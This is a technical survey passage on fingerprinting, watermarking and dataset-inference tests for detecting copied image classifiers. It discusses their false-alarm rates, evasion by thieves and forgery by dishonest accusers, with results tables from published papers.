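The correlation matrix is also more reliable than the match rate when a thief changes the labels. If a copy outputs "cat" wherever the source model outputs "dog", and "frog" wherever the source outputs "deer", its match rate drops sharply but its correlation matrix stays the same. This matters when a thief retrains the copy for a related task, because the expected labels may no longer exist.

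SAC can also work when the suspect service returns only labels. Guan and colleagues replace each label with a list of class probabilities, with most of the probability on that label and the rest spread evenly over the other classes. Any two images then have a similarity of 1 if their labels match and a fixed lower value if they don't, so the matrix records only which images the model puts in the same class.

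### SAC's results on CIFAR-10

Guan and colleagues split the CIFAR-10 training set into equal halves, one for the owner and one for the attacker. They trained independent models and extracted copies in four architectures, with five models of each. The table gives the AUCs for each test. The last column covers copies that the thief extracted using only labels and then trained further with adversarial training.

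| Test | Pruning | Soft-label extraction | Hard-label extraction | Hard-label plus adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPGuard | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.54 |
| Conferrable examples | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.52 |
| Entangled watermark | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| SAC-w | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

After adversarial training, the two fingerprints that rely on manufactured images did little better than guessing. The training lowered the copies' accuracy by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points, a loss a thief might accept. SAC-w, which uses unaltered photographs, still detected the copies, evidently because learning to ignore faint noise did not change the relations between their answers enough to hide them.

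The results were less one-sided on Tiny-ImageNet, where conferrable examples also reached an AUC of 1.00 against hard-label copies. After adversarial training, the entangled watermark scored 1.00, SAC-w 0.92 and conferrable examples 0.78.

SAC also recognised copies that the thief had adapted to ten classes from CIFAR-100, as long as the judge could see probabilities. With labels alone, the AUC was 1.0 for copies that still performed the original task, 0.9 for adapted copies in which the thief had retrained only the last layer, and 0.0 for those in which the thief had retrained the whole network. An AUC of 0.0 means that every independent model looked more like a copy than any real copy did.

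An AUC of 1.00 is less conclusive than it looks because the experiment had only 20 innocent models, five in each of four architectures. By the ranking argument, a suspect that looks more like a copy than all 20 has a p-value of 1/21, or about 0.05. Because of how the data was divided, the experiment also doesn't show how the test would score a model that an innocent developer had trained on the owner's photographs with their correct labels.

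The method also lacks a settled threshold. Guan and colleagues suggest setting it halfway between the mean score of innocent models and the mean score of adversarially trained copies, but leave the best choice to future work. As with Liu and colleagues' mixed rule, the threshold then depends on the scores of the owner's practice copies.

In one experiment, Guan and colleagues removed SAC-w's filter, using the source model's mistakes without first checking them against copies. The AUC against hard-label copies was 0.88, the same as with ordinary photographs. But this version could draw its mistakes from only 100 photographs, whereas SAC-w normally draws on thousands. A source model with 87.3% accuracy would misclassify about 13 of the 100. Since 50 misclassified images were enough for SAC-w to detect the various kinds of copy, the lower AUC may be due more to the small number of images than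 to the missing filter, as Guan and colleagues partly acknowledge.

To avoid needing so many photographs, they also built SAC-m, which makes hard samples with CutMix, a technique that pastes a patch of one photograph into another. On CIFAR-10, SAC-m also flips the images. It matched SAC-w's AUCs in the table except after adversarial training, where it scored 0.92. SAC-m needs no practice copies, so preparing the test took 4.5 seconds, compared with 40 minutes for SAC-w and about seven hours for conferrable examples.

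### The source model's mistakes as a baseline

In *Queries, Representation & Detection* (2024), Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues asked whether fingerprints need to be so elaborate. Their baseline collects ordinary images that the source model gets wrong and checks whether the suspect gives the same wrong answers. They call it the Anna Karenina heuristic, after Tolstoy's remark that happy families are all alike and unhappy ones are each unhappy in their own way. Independent classifiers share more mistakes than this comparison suggests, but the test only needs some of their mistakes to differ.

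An exact copy always passes. For an independent model, let $\delta_C$ be the share of the source model's errors on which the two models give different answers. This is the chance that a test with one randomly chosen error clears the innocent model. Let $\delta$ be the share of all images on which they differ, and $\alpha$ and $\alpha'$ the accuracies of the source and suspect models. Godinot and colleagues prove that

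$$\delta_C \ge \frac{\delta - (1 - \alpha')}{1 - \alpha}$$

When the source model is right and the suspect disagrees, the suspect must be wrong, so this happens on at most $1 - \alpha'$ of all images. Any further disagreement has to occur on images the source model gets wrong. If both models are 90% accurate and disagree on 14% of images, they disagree on at least 4 of the 10 percentage points where the source model is wrong. The test then clears the innocent model at least 40% of the time.

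The guarantee disappears for very similar innocent models. Jiang and colleagues study a regularity in which two networks that differ only in their random seed disagree about as often as each one errs. When this holds, the numerator is zero, and so is the guaranteed chance of clearing the innocent model. The actual chance can be much higher. It would be about 64% for Hepburn and colleagues' ResNets, which repeated roughly 36% of each other's exact mistakes.

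Godinot and colleagues compared the baseline with existing fingerprints on SAC's own CIFAR-10 benchmark and on ModelReuse, which contains classifiers for flowers and dog breeds. For each test, they set the threshold so that it flagged at most 5% of innocent models and counted how many copies it caught. With 100 queries, the results for extracted copies were:

| Test | Soft-label | Hard-label | Hard-label plus adversarial training |
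|---|---|---|---|
| Random images | 46% | 7% | 6% |
| IPGuard | 64% | 12% | 2% |
| Source model's errors | 78% | 46% | 92% |
| SAC | 81% | 59% | 100% |

This is good evidence for hard samples. Replacing random images with the source model's errors raised detection of hard-label copies from 7% to 46%, while accusing models at random would have caught 5%. SAC's comparison of relations added another 13 percentage points for hard-label copies, but only 3 for soft-label copies. Most of the gain over random images therefore came from the choice of images, which required no watermark, noise or specially trained reference models. The baseline also needs only labels from the suspect service.

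Combining the two ideas can help. Starting IPGuard's search from misclassified images raised its detection rate on ModelReuse by 10 percentage points. Most tests stopped improving after 50 to 100 queries, and SAC caught fewer copies with 400 queries than with 100. Godinot and colleagues suspect that all models' correlation matrices become more alike as the number of query images grows.

SAC also looks weaker in the retest than its AUCs suggested, missing about four in ten hard-label copies when the threshold allowed 5% false alarms. The adversarially trained copies in the table come only from SAC's own benchmark, while the hard-label column also includes ModelReuse, where copies and innocent models overlapped much more. The adversarially trained copies may therefore look easier to detect because of the benchmark rather than the training. Models in SAC's benchmark varied less, and its copies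 and innocent models were easy to tell apart by the mistakes they shared with the source model. Godinot and colleagues conclude that the benchmark is especially well suited to SAC and may overstate how well fingerprints work.

Accusing someone on the basis of even the better tests alone would be risky. The test using the source model's errors caught fewer than half of the hard-label copies at a 5% false alarm rate. An owner who wanted a 1% rate would have to raise the threshold and catch fewer still. Identifying a modified copy of the weights is much easier. In this comparison, SAC and the baseline each caught every fine-tuned copy and more than 90% of the pruned ones.

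### Collages of four classes

An owner can also lower the innocent match rate by building triggers whose expected answers an independently trained model is unlikely to give. This works only if the triggers share enough with ordinary images for a copy to inherit those answers.

*DeepTracer* does this with collages. The owner uses an unmarked model to compute the average features of each class, sorts these averages into four clusters, and picks the class nearest the centre of each cluster. On CIFAR-10, this gave airplane, cat, horse and truck. The owner shrinks one photograph from each of these four classes to a quarter of its size and combines them into one image. The owner then labels every collage with the class to which the unmarked model assigns the lowest probability, in this case "frog".

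The source model trains on the collages along with its ordinary images. An extra loss term pulls together the outputs for images with the same label and pushes different classes apart, so the outputs for collages labeled "frog" end up close to those for real frogs. The thief's queries contain no collages, but they contain the kinds of features the owner used to make the collages.

A filter then keeps the collages that the source model and a practice copy label "frog" but an unmarked model does not. From these, it selects as triggers the 2,000 on which the practice copy is most confident. The paper reports that unmarked models matched 0% of the triggers. This is partly a result of the filter, but even before filtering, unmarked models matched only 0.07% on CIFAR-10, so choosing an implausible label had already prevented nearly all such matches.

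A more useful test varied how the innocent models were trained:

| Training of the innocent model | Match rate |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.06% |
| Similar photographs from another collection | 0.87% |
| CIFAR-10 with CutMix | 4.50% |
| CIFAR-10 with the *MEA-Defender* watermark | 5.93% |
| CIFAR-10 with DeepTracer, using other classes and another label | 7.64% |

The match rate for independent models rises when their developers also train on combined images, but it stays well below DeepTracer's 20% threshold. CutMix, which combines images, is an ordinary way to improve accuracy, so an owner can't assume that competitors have never trained on anything like a collage. These match rates are still far lower than those estimated for MAT.

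Copies usually scored far above the 20% threshold. In one CIFAR-10 extraction attack, soft-label copies matched 99% of the triggers and hard-label copies matched 75%, even though they were only 76% and 67% accurate, compared with 86% for the source model. When the thief queried with CIFAR-10 images and used the same architecture as the owner, the copy was 83% accurate and matched 83% of the triggers. A DenseNet copy with the same accuracy matched 42%. A thief who knew exactly how the owner made the collages, including the four classes, could fine-tune the copy on similar collages with random labels and lower the match rate to 27%, slightly above the threshold.

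*DeepTracer* also calculates that a false alarm is practically impossible. The calculation treats the 2,000 triggers as independent guesses, each with a one in ten chance of matching, which makes 400 matches extremely unlikely. But all the triggers have the same structure and label, so an independent network that classifies one of these collages as a frog may well do the same with hundreds of others. If one independent model in fifty did this, the false alarm rate would be 2%, regardless of the number of triggers.

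### Pictures from outside the task

Xiao and colleagues consider thieves who extract a model and then try to remove its watermark. Most watermarks designed to survive extraction use altered versions of ordinary images with new labels, which puts them just across a decision boundary from the originals. Xiao and colleagues' attack exploits this by adding strong adversarial noise to a small set of ordinary images, giving them random labels, and fine-tuning the copy on them together with the clean images. It also resets the copy's last layer and pushes it away from its old weights.

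On a CIFAR-10 source model, the attack cut the entangled watermark's match rate from 99.9% to 8.8%, which is below the rate for independently trained models, and lowered accuracy by half a percentage point. The attack used only 5% of the usual training data. Xiao and colleagues did not test it on MAT, whose triggers are unaltered photographs, so it is unclear how much of a hard-sample watermark would survive.

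The Class-Feature Watermark uses unaltered images. The owner collects pictures from several classes unrelated to the task and trains the source model to treat them all as one class. An independently trained model should spread these pictures over many labels, because it wasn't trained to group them. The added data is only 0.2% to 0.3% of the training set.

Unrelated pictures would normally transfer badly to a copy, as Adi and colleagues' abstract images did, so Xiao and colleagues add two terms to the training loss. One makes the network's average features for the added pictures resemble those for ordinary images, so a thief who copies the main task also copies much of the mark. The other keeps the added pictures' features close together, so extraction is less likely to scatter them. On CIFAR-10, copies scored 70% without the two terms and 94% with both.

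The judge adds the share of pictures with the watermark label to the share with a second label. The second label counts because many of the pictures moved to it together after a removal attack, so the group stayed partly intact. Like SAC, the test checks whether the suspect model treats certain images alike. The table gives results for two extraction attacks, before and after the thief tried to remove the watermark.

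| Task | Unmarked models | Copies | Copies after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12% | 94% and 88% | 79% and 75% |
| CIFAR-20, with broader classes than CIFAR-100 | 7% | 85% and 81% | 71% and 65% |
| ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet | 11% | 87% and 83% | 77% and 73% |
| DBPedia, text classification | 15% | 97% and 94% | 89% and 81% |
| Speech Commands | 9% | 95% and 94% | 82% and 79% |

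The paper's summary gives 70.15% as the lowest score after extraction and removal, but one CIFAR-20 result is lower, at 64.67%. That is still far above the rates for independently trained models. The watermark lowered the source model's accuracy by less than half a percentage point on every task except ImageNette, where it fell by 2.7 points.

The rates for independent models depend on which pictures the owner chooses. Xiao and colleagues warn that pictures too unlike the task's data can produce many false alarms, presumably because an ordinary network may give them all the same label. They let an owner claim a model only if the added pictures score at least 0.98 out of 1 for similarity to the task's data. This rule again requires some resemblance to ordinary images, though much less than a hard sample has.

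An owner could also use the second label to accuse an innocent developer. Suppose an independent model gives the watermark label to 5% of the pictures and calls 35% of them ships. An owner who chose "ship" as the second label after seeing these answers would report a score of 40%. Xiao and colleagues found that the second label is predictable from the watermark label, so the owner can name both in the commitment made before the dispute. The judge should then score the reference models with the same two labels.

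## Can traces of the training data serve as evidence instead?

The tests so far look for unusual answers that a copy shares with the source model. *Dataset Inference* (Maini, Yaghini and Papernot, 2021) proposed looking for traces of the owner's training images instead. A classifier usually has higher confidence on images it trained on than on similar new ones, and a copy may inherit some of that difference from the source model. The owner knows which images to check, unlike a thief who only queried the model.

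### How dataset inference works

The test first measures how far an image lies from the suspect model's decision boundary. The judge picks a random pattern of noise and adds it to the image in small steps until the model's label changes. More steps mean a greater distance. Maini and colleagues call this procedure Blind Walk and repeat it 30 times per image, with up to 50 steps each time, to get 30 distances. The procedure works even if the suspect service returns only labels.

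To turn the distances into a score, the owner makes the same measurements on the source model, using both its training images and images it was not trained on. A small network then learns to tell the two groups apart from the distances alone.

In the last step, the judge measures equal numbers of the owner's training images and unseen images on the suspect model, scores them with the small network, and compares the two groups' scores with a t-test. If the training images score as significantly more familiar, the judge declares the model stolen. Otherwise the result is "inconclusive". The effect size is the difference between the groups' average scores.

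The test does not rely on shared errors, so it can work even if the suspect model classifies every image correctly, as long as some images lie farther from the model's decision boundary than others. Like other fingerprints, it works on a model that has already been trained.

Maini and colleagues explain the extra room with a simple linear classifier. Each input consists of a useful signal and $D$ random numbers with variance $\sigma^2$. Training adds up the examples, so the finished weights contain a little of each example's own noise. When the classifier sees a training example again, that noise matches itself and raises the margin (here, the score in favour of the correct answer) by an average of

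$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[y f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[y f(x)] = D\sigma^2$$

For a single example, the noise from all the others hides this gap. With 50,000 training examples and $D = 900$, the gap is $900\sigma^2$, but the margins vary by about $6{,}700\sigma^2$, so a guess about whether one example was in the training set would be right about 53% of the time. Averaging over all 50,000 examples makes the gap unmistakable.

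In practice, the owner wants to reveal far fewer images. The table gives the effect size and p-value on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 when the owner reveals only ten training images.

| Suspect model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 1.82, $10^{-42}$ | 1.97, $10^{-44}$ |
| Fine-tuned copy | 1.84, $10^{-27}$ | 1.42, $10^{-10}$ |
| Trained on the owner's images with another architecture | 1.40, $10^{-10}$ | 1.47, $10^{-14}$ |
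| Soft-label copy | 1.05, $10^{-4}$ | 0.18, $10^{-1}$ |
| Hard-label copy | 1.01, $10^{-4}$ | 0.11, $10^{-1}$ |
| Independent model | −0.40, 0.68 | −1.79, 1 |

The extracted copies learned from the source model's outputs on other photographs. A copy that reproduces the source model's decision boundary also reproduces some of the extra distance between that boundary and the training images, even if the thief never sees those images. The trace is weaker than in a fine-tuned copy, and on CIFAR-100 ten images were not enough to detect it. Revealing about 40 images lowered the p-value for the soft-label copy to 0.01.

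### Two teams with the same public dataset

Maini and colleagues tested nearly the same situation as two teams independently training classifiers on ImageNet. They used three publicly available ImageNet models, with a Wide ResNet as the source model and AlexNet and Inception V3 as suspects. Dataset inference flagged both suspects with ten images, at p-values of about $10^{-3}$ or lower.

They counted this as a success because the experiment simulated the theft of the whole dataset, and both suspect models had learned from the ImageNet training set. But an accusation that AlexNet's developers had copied the Wide ResNet would be false. Liu and colleagues point out this problem with dataset inference, which treats a model trained on the same data as stolen "even if it was trained independently".

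A threshold low enough to catch every copy would also flag at least one independent model as stolen. On CIFAR-10, the highest-scoring independent model reached 90% on a normalised effect size, while the lowest-scoring copy reached 72.8%. The highest-scoring independent model also scored higher than the lowest-scoring copy on ten ImageNet classes (76.5% against 62.6%) and on CelebA (20.0% against 8.2%).

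Training on only some of the owner's images can be enough to make a model look stolen. Maini and colleagues trained suspect models on one part of SVHN, a collection of house-number images, plus varying shares of the owner's images from another part. The p-value was 0.008 when 30% of the owner's images were included and 0.31 when none were. An innocent developer whose dataset partly overlaps with the owner's could therefore be accused too.

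The test is more useful when the dispute is about the data. Liu and colleagues ran it honestly on Amazon's Rekognition service, using a model trained on CelebA, and got an effect size of 0.0. They conclude that Amazon had probably not trained on those photographs. (An accuser can also rig the test, which is a separate problem.)

### False alarms without any shared images

Szyller, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference*, found that the test can fail even when the owner and an innocent developer share no training images. They randomly split the CIFAR-10 training set into two halves of 25,000 images. The owner trained on one half and the innocent developer on the other. The unseen comparison images came from the CIFAR-10 test set.

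With ten images from the owner's half, the innocent model had an average effect size of 1.14, compared with 1.62 for the source model, and a p-value of about $10^{-8}$. On CIFAR-100, the innocent model's effect size was 0.32, with a p-value of about $10^{-2}$. Revealing more of the owner's images, up to 100, strengthened the false accusation.

According to Szyller and colleagues, this did not show up in the original experiments because the independent model had trained on the comparison images. That training leaves a larger margin around those images, which lowers the effect size and makes a false alarm less likely. A competitor's model would not normally have trained on them, so a false alarm would be more likely.

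Szyller and colleagues argue that models trained on data from the same distribution end up with similar margins, and they prove a version of this for a class of neural networks. That would explain why the innocent model resembles the source model, but it doesn't fully explain the false alarm. The innocent model was trained on neither the owner's half nor the test set, so it should have treated the two groups of photographs alike if they were interchangeable. A systematic difference between the groups, or in how the procedure handles them, seems a more likely cause. It would also explain why using more images made the result worse, whereas random scatter would have averaged out.

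Szyller and colleagues tried two fixes, and both failed. When they added some of the innocent developer's images to the unseen group for training the scoring network, the p-value was still about $10^{-11}$. Using a larger scoring network gave a p-value of about $10^{-7}$.

Raising the threshold may not help either. On CIFAR-10, the innocent model had an effect size of 1.14, higher than the 1.05 and 1.01 of Maini and colleagues' extracted copies. On CIFAR-100, it had 0.32, against 0.18 and 0.11 for the copies. The two papers used different amounts of training data, so the comparison is rough. Still, a threshold high enough to clear Szyller and colleagues' innocent models might well miss extraction, the kind of theft that is hardest to prove in other ways.

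This false alarm doesn't always occur. In the SVHN experiment, a model trained on a different part of the dataset was not flagged as stolen, and its p-value rose as the owner revealed more images. An owner can't know in advance whether a false alarm will occur without training reference models on similar but separate data.

The owner could get firmer protection against false alarms by dividing a private collection at random before training, then training on one half and keeping the other secret for comparison. A model developed without either half can't depend on the draw, so the false alarm rate for such models would follow from the randomisation alone, much as it does for randomly drawn trigger labels, provided that the owner trains the scoring network on other images. This would still not protect a developer who had legitimately trained on the same photographs as the owner.

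Thieves can also evade the test. Szyller and colleagues trained a model on the owner's full dataset but used adversarial training, which changes how far the training images lie from the model's decision boundaries. On CIFAR-10, the effect size fell from 1.59 to 0.12 and the p-value rose to 0.15, so the test did not identify the model as stolen. The model's accuracy fell from 92% to 86% on CIFAR-10, and accuracy fell by 13 percentage points on CIFAR-100. Letting the judge add more noise did not restore detection.

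### Removing what the models have in common

Many developers now start from a large public vision model and fine-tune it on their own images. In *Holmes*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested dataset inference in this setting. They split CIFAR-10 into two halves and fine-tuned a VGG16 on one and a ResNet18 on the other, both starting from ImageNet weights.

Dataset inference flagged each model as a copy of the other, with p-values of $10^{-28}$ for the VGG16 and $10^{-48}$ for the ResNet18. It also flagged a VGG16 that was only 64% accurate after fine-tuning on heavily distorted images, with a p-value of $10^{-21}$. All three p-values are much smaller than the $10^{-4}$ that Maini and colleagues obtained for real extracted copies.

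Holmes, the method that Zhu and colleagues propose, tries to separate what the source model learned from its own training images from what any model for the task would learn. The owner first finds the training images on which the source model has the lowest loss, meaning those it has learned best. The owner then builds two more models:

- The poisoned model $P$ starts as the source model. The owner stamps a pattern on the best-learned images, gives them all one chosen label, and fine-tunes the model on them together with the other, unaltered images. This is meant to disrupt what the model remembers about the selected images while preserving its general ability.
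- The benign model $B$ starts from the same public model as the source model did. The owner fine-tunes it on the training set with the best-learned images left out.

For each selected image $x$, the owner computes how the outputs of the source model $V$ and the benign model differ from those of the poisoned model:

$$O_V(x) = V(x) - P(x), \qquad O_B(x) = B(x) - P(x)$$

Subtracting $P$ should cancel most of what the models have in common. A small classifier learns to distinguish the first kind of difference from the second. To test a suspect model $S$, the judge computes $S(x) - P(x)$ for a sample of the selected images and uses a t-test to decide whether the results look more like the source model's. The suspect service must return its full outputs, not just labels.

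Zhu and colleagues tested Holmes on versions of CLIP that they fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 and on 200 ImageNet classes. They report that it detects thefts ranging from direct copying to soft-label and hard-label extraction. Their independent models started from a different version of CLIP and trained on TinyImages for the CIFAR-10 case and on 200 other classes for ImageNet.

That is an easier control than two teams that train on the same public dataset. Holmes would probably have trouble with the harder case, because the main difference between $V$ and $B$ is that $V$ trained on the selected images and $B$ did not. An innocent developer who fine-tuned the same public model on the same photographs would also have trained on those images. Removing common features may reduce false alarms between teams with similar data, but it doesn't by itself distinguish a copied model from one trained independently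 on the same data.

Planting a trace in the training data could distinguish a stolen model from one trained independently on the same public data. Zhu and colleagues also tested an earlier method, MOVE, in which the owner repaints 10% of the training images in a particular artistic style and keeps their correct labels. A developer who trained on the public originals would never have seen the repainted images. When the source model was a ResNet18 trained from scratch, the test recognised a direct copy with a p-value of $10^{-15}$. When the owner fine-tuned a pretrained model instead, that model classified only 18% of the repainted images correctly, and the test failed to recognise even a direct copy (p = 0.55). The pretrained model's existing features apparently kept it from learning the new style.

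### Proving ownership through membership

Membership inference is the related problem of deciding whether a particular item was in a model's training set. Hu, Lu and colleagues (2023) turned it into an ownership test in *VeriDIP* by combining results for several of the owner's training items. They criticised dataset inference for needing up to 1,500 queries per image, which could alert a thief.

*VeriDIP* works best with training items that leave an unusually strong trace in the model. The owner finds these in advance by training many models and checking which items most affect the decision boundary. On CIFAR-10 and a collection of clothing images, the owner had to reveal fewer than five training images to identify the stolen copies. On tables of personal data, which models memorise less, the owner had to reveal dozens of records. *VeriDIP* assumes that the training data is secret, so it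 doesn't protect a developer who obtained the same data legitimately from being wrongly accused.

More recent work applies the idea to diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. In *Membership is Ownership* (Jiang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), the owner keeps part of the training set secret as evidence. The judge adds noise to each evidence image $x$, has the suspect model predict the noise, and uses the prediction to reconstruct the image as $\hat{x}_0$. The error per pixel value is

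$$e_t(x) = \frac{\lVert x - \hat{x}_0 \rVert_2^2}{H \times W \times C}$$

where $H$, $W$ and $C$ are the image's height, width and number of colour channels, and $t$ is the noise level. Models reconstruct their training images more accurately than new ones. The judge repeats this at 50 noise levels and takes the 25th percentile of the errors. A separate predictor estimates how low that figure would be for an image outside the training set, and the judge flags the image if the measured error is unusually low.

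The table shows how many training images the test flagged in the owners' own models, at two target false alarm rates per image.

| Model's training data | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 75% | 63% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73% | 59% |
| STL-10, a collection of larger photographs | 99% | 99% |
| CelebA | 85% | 79% |
| 1,000 photographs used to fine-tune Stable Diffusion | 86–91% | 79–84% |

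These rates are high for such strict targets, but they apply to single images. The judge accuses a model only if it produces significantly more flagged images than the target rate predicts, with a p-value below $10^{-6}$. With 5,000 evidence images and a target rate of one in 1,000, an innocent model should produce about five flags, and 20 would be enough for an accusation. The owner's CIFAR-10 model would produce well over 3,000.

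The gap leaves plenty of room for a higher threshold, which the judge may need. If an innocent model's true false alarm rate were one in 200, the model would produce about 25 flags and usually fail the test. This could happen if a competitor's model reconstructs all images better than the owner's does. A second check tests whether the source model reconstructs the evidence images much better than public reference models do, but it doesn't involve the suspect model, so it can't clear an innocent one.

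The choice of reference models also leaves the central case unresolved. For CIFAR-10, the reference was a public Google model trained on the same dataset that supplied the evidence images. Jiang and colleagues describe the reference's training data as separate from the evidence set, which is hard to reconcile with that choice. It would be informative to treat the Google model as the suspect and count how many evidence images the test flags.

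The trace survived modest changes to a stolen CIFAR-10 model's weights, such as brief fine-tuning or added random noise, but not distillation. Jiang and colleagues trained a new diffusion model on 50,000 images generated by the owner's model. The test flagged none of the evidence images at either target rate, so a judge would have cleared a model trained entirely on the owner's output.

### Was the data used, or the model copied?

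Tests of training data and tests of copied behaviour can disagree in both directions. Dataset inference flagged AlexNet, which was trained on the same data as the Wide ResNet but not copied from it. The distilled diffusion model was a copy, but the membership test found no trace of the owner's images. Dataset inference did find traces in extracted classifiers, so a data test can sometimes detect copying, but it can't show on its own how the traces got there.

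Traces of training data are stronger evidence when the data is private. Suppose a hospital trains a classifier on X-rays that it has never shared, and a reliable test finds traces of them in a company's model. The company must have obtained either the X-rays or something derived from them, such as the hospital's model or its answers. The hospital may not know which, but it has good evidence that the company's model is not independent.

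The images must be private, and storing them on the owner's servers doesn't guarantee that. A supplier may have sold the same images to a competitor, or both developers may have collected them from the same websites. Szyller and colleagues give the example of a vendor that generates a separate synthetic dataset for each client from one distribution. No client receives another's data, but their models could still trigger the kind of false alarm seen on CIFAR-10. The owner therefore needs comparison images from the same source as the training images, preferably set aside at random.

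The test also relies on private images staying secret, but the judge has to send some of them to the suspect's service to run it. Even ten may be too many for a hospital to disclose. Szyller and colleagues suggest cryptographic methods that would let the service classify an image without seeing it, but the suspect would have to install the software for this.

Traces of the training data are not evidence of theft if the owner's model was trained only on public images such as CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, because a competitor could have trained on the same images independently. The owner has to show that the competitor's model inherited something from the owner's model itself.

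## What if the accuser chooses the samples in bad faith?

An innocent model can match an honest owner's trigger set by accident, but a dishonest accuser can also arrange a match. In the simplest method, which takes almost no skill, someone who has copied a model runs it on a few thousand photographs, keeps 100 that it gets wrong, and presents them with its wrong answers as a secret watermark. The model will match all 100. Godinot and colleagues' honest baseline test starts from the same kind of list, so a judge who sees only the images and the match rate can't tell whether the accuser owns the model or copied it.

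*Explanation as a Watermark* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) attributes the problem to the usual test, which records only whether the model makes the expected mistake on each trigger, even though every classifier makes mistakes. The paper calls such watermarks "zero-bit" because they carry no message, such as the owner's name.

### A message outside the predicted label

Their alternative doesn't change the predicted label, so the mark doesn't take up any of the limited information the label can carry about the true class. The owner picks a trigger image, keeps its correct label and divides the image into $k$ patches. To read the mark, the judge hides patches and records the probability the model assigns to the correct label. A linear regression then gives each patch a weight, and the sign of each weight is one bit of the message.

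In the default setting, the judge hides one patch at a time. A patch counts as a 1 roughly when hiding it lowers the probability more than hiding an average patch does. If a model gives "horse" 90% with one patch hidden, 94% with another, and 92% on average, the first patch is a 1 and the second is a 0.

Let $E_i$ be the weight of patch $i$ and $W_i$ the bit that the owner wants there, written as +1 or −1. The owner fine-tunes the model to reduce

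$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} \max(0,\; \varepsilon - E_i W_i)$$

along with the ordinary training loss. The penalty for a patch disappears once its weight has the right sign and a size of at least $\varepsilon$.

On CIFAR-10 and 100 ImageNet classes, Shao and colleagues embedded up to 1,024 bits, enough for a small picture of the letters "AI", and recovered at least 98.9% of them. Accuracy usually fell by less than one percentage point, but the worst drop on ImageNet was from 76.4% to 72.8%. Independent models matched between 39% and 66% of the bits, compared with about half expected by chance. The lowest p-value for an independent image classifier was 0.012, just above the 0.01 cutoff for an accusation. Across 36 such tests, there is about a one in three chance of getting at least one value that low.

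The mark also survived fine-tuning and pruning, but both attacks start from the stolen weights. A copy trained from scratch on the model's answers is a harder case. If the service returns only labels, the judge needs many more queries. The judge recovered 57% of a 256-bit mark with 256 masked images, which is close to guessing, and 95% when 4,096 masked images were used for both embedding and reading.

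A watermark that carries a message can still be forged. Blackmarks, the older scheme that sorts the classes into two groups, also reads one bit from each trigger, but a forger can spell any message by ordering the triggers suitably. For their own scheme, Shao and colleagues calculate that a forged trigger succeeds with probability $1/2^k$, which is negligible for 256 bits, but they assume that the forger picks images at random.

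A forger could instead leave the model alone and adjust an image until its patches spell the forger's name. *FIT-Print* (Shao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) does nearly this for honest purposes. In one test, an unmodified model reproduced every bit of a chosen 256-bit logo. A thief can also fine-tune a second mark into the stolen model. When Shao and colleagues tried this, both marks were readable, the thief's with 82% accuracy and the owner's with 90%. They propose that owners register their marks with a date.

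### What dates can settle

Liu and colleagues recommend that the owner make a cryptographic commitment to the owner's identity, the model, the trigger images and their labels, and post it on a public, timestamped board before releasing the model. This adds a name and a certified date to Adi and colleagues' commitment scheme. The owner's date will be earlier than the thief's, whether the thief collected natural mistakes, adjusted noise on images or trained a second watermark into the model.

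Researchers had earlier tried to make forgery itself difficult. Fan and colleagues, who showed in 2019 how to forge a mark with noise, proposed a "passport" to prevent this. Certain layers of the network compute their scaling factors from this secret input, so the network should work well only with the right passport. According to Liu and colleagues, Chen and colleagues showed in 2023 that an attacker can use a different passport and keep the accuracy, because other scaling factors can also work well. A dated commitment that names the owner is a simpler way to link the model to a person.

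Another proposal, proof-of-learning, has the owner save intermediate versions of the model so that a judge can replay the training. It fails if the thief changes the stolen model even slightly, and later work showed that a thief can fake the record with less computation than the original training took.

Registration dates protect only developers who register their models, and Liu and colleagues knew of no existing model with such a timestamp. If an innocent developer hasn't registered a model, an accuser can query it once it is finished, tailor misleading images to it and then register them. The judge then has no certified date for the developer's model to compare with the date of the images.

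Even universal registration would not stop an accuser who prepares a false claim before the other developer's model exists, because the accuser would have the earlier date.

### Matching a model that doesn't exist yet

A dishonest accuser relies on adversarial examples that fool many models. They train several models for the task, alter ordinary photographs slightly until these models make the intended mistakes, and register the altered photographs. Models that other people train later will often make the same mistakes.

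Liu and colleagues tried this against six ownership tests. Four have come up before: Adi and colleagues' abstract pictures, entangled watermarks, conferrable examples and dataset inference. The fifth is a "blind" watermark, whose triggers look like ordinary photographs. In the sixth, DAWN, the service returns wrong answers to a small share of queries instead of marking the model, and a thief's copy learns those answers.

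On CIFAR-10, the suspect model had a different architecture from the accuser's and was trained on separate photographs. On CelebA, the suspect was Amazon's commercial Rekognition service, whose architecture and training data Liu and colleagues didn't know. The table gives each false claim's match rate, then the mixed threshold (which averages independent models and copies) and the extracted threshold (the lowest match rate among copies). The figures for dataset inference are normalised effect sizes.

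| Test | CIFAR-10: claim | Mixed | Extracted | Rekognition: claim | Mixed | Extracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract pictures | 94% | 29% | 48% | 68% | 42% | 59% |
| Entangled watermark | 69% | 33% | 64% | 68% | 3% | 2% |
| Blind watermark | 94% | 62% | 100% | 68% | 56% | 56% |
| DAWN | 69% | 39% | 76% | 68% | 26% | 45% |
| Conferrable examples | 94% | 58% | 87% | 68% | 29% | 36% |
| Dataset inference | 100% | 81% | 73% | 100% | 14% | 8% |

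Every false claim exceeded the mixed threshold, both here and on a set of ten ImageNet classes. Liu and colleagues name the blind watermark as the one exception at the extracted threshold. Its copies matched 100% of the triggers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, so a false claim would have had to match every trigger too. Their figures show a second exception: the DAWN claim on CIFAR-10 reached 69%, below the threshold of 76%. That claim did succeed when the accuser's model had the same architecture or training data as the suspect's.

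The 68% match rate on Rekognition is less impressive than it looks, because the task has only two labels and random guessing would match half of the triggers. But the expected answers are wrong, and a good commercial service should seldom give wrong answers.

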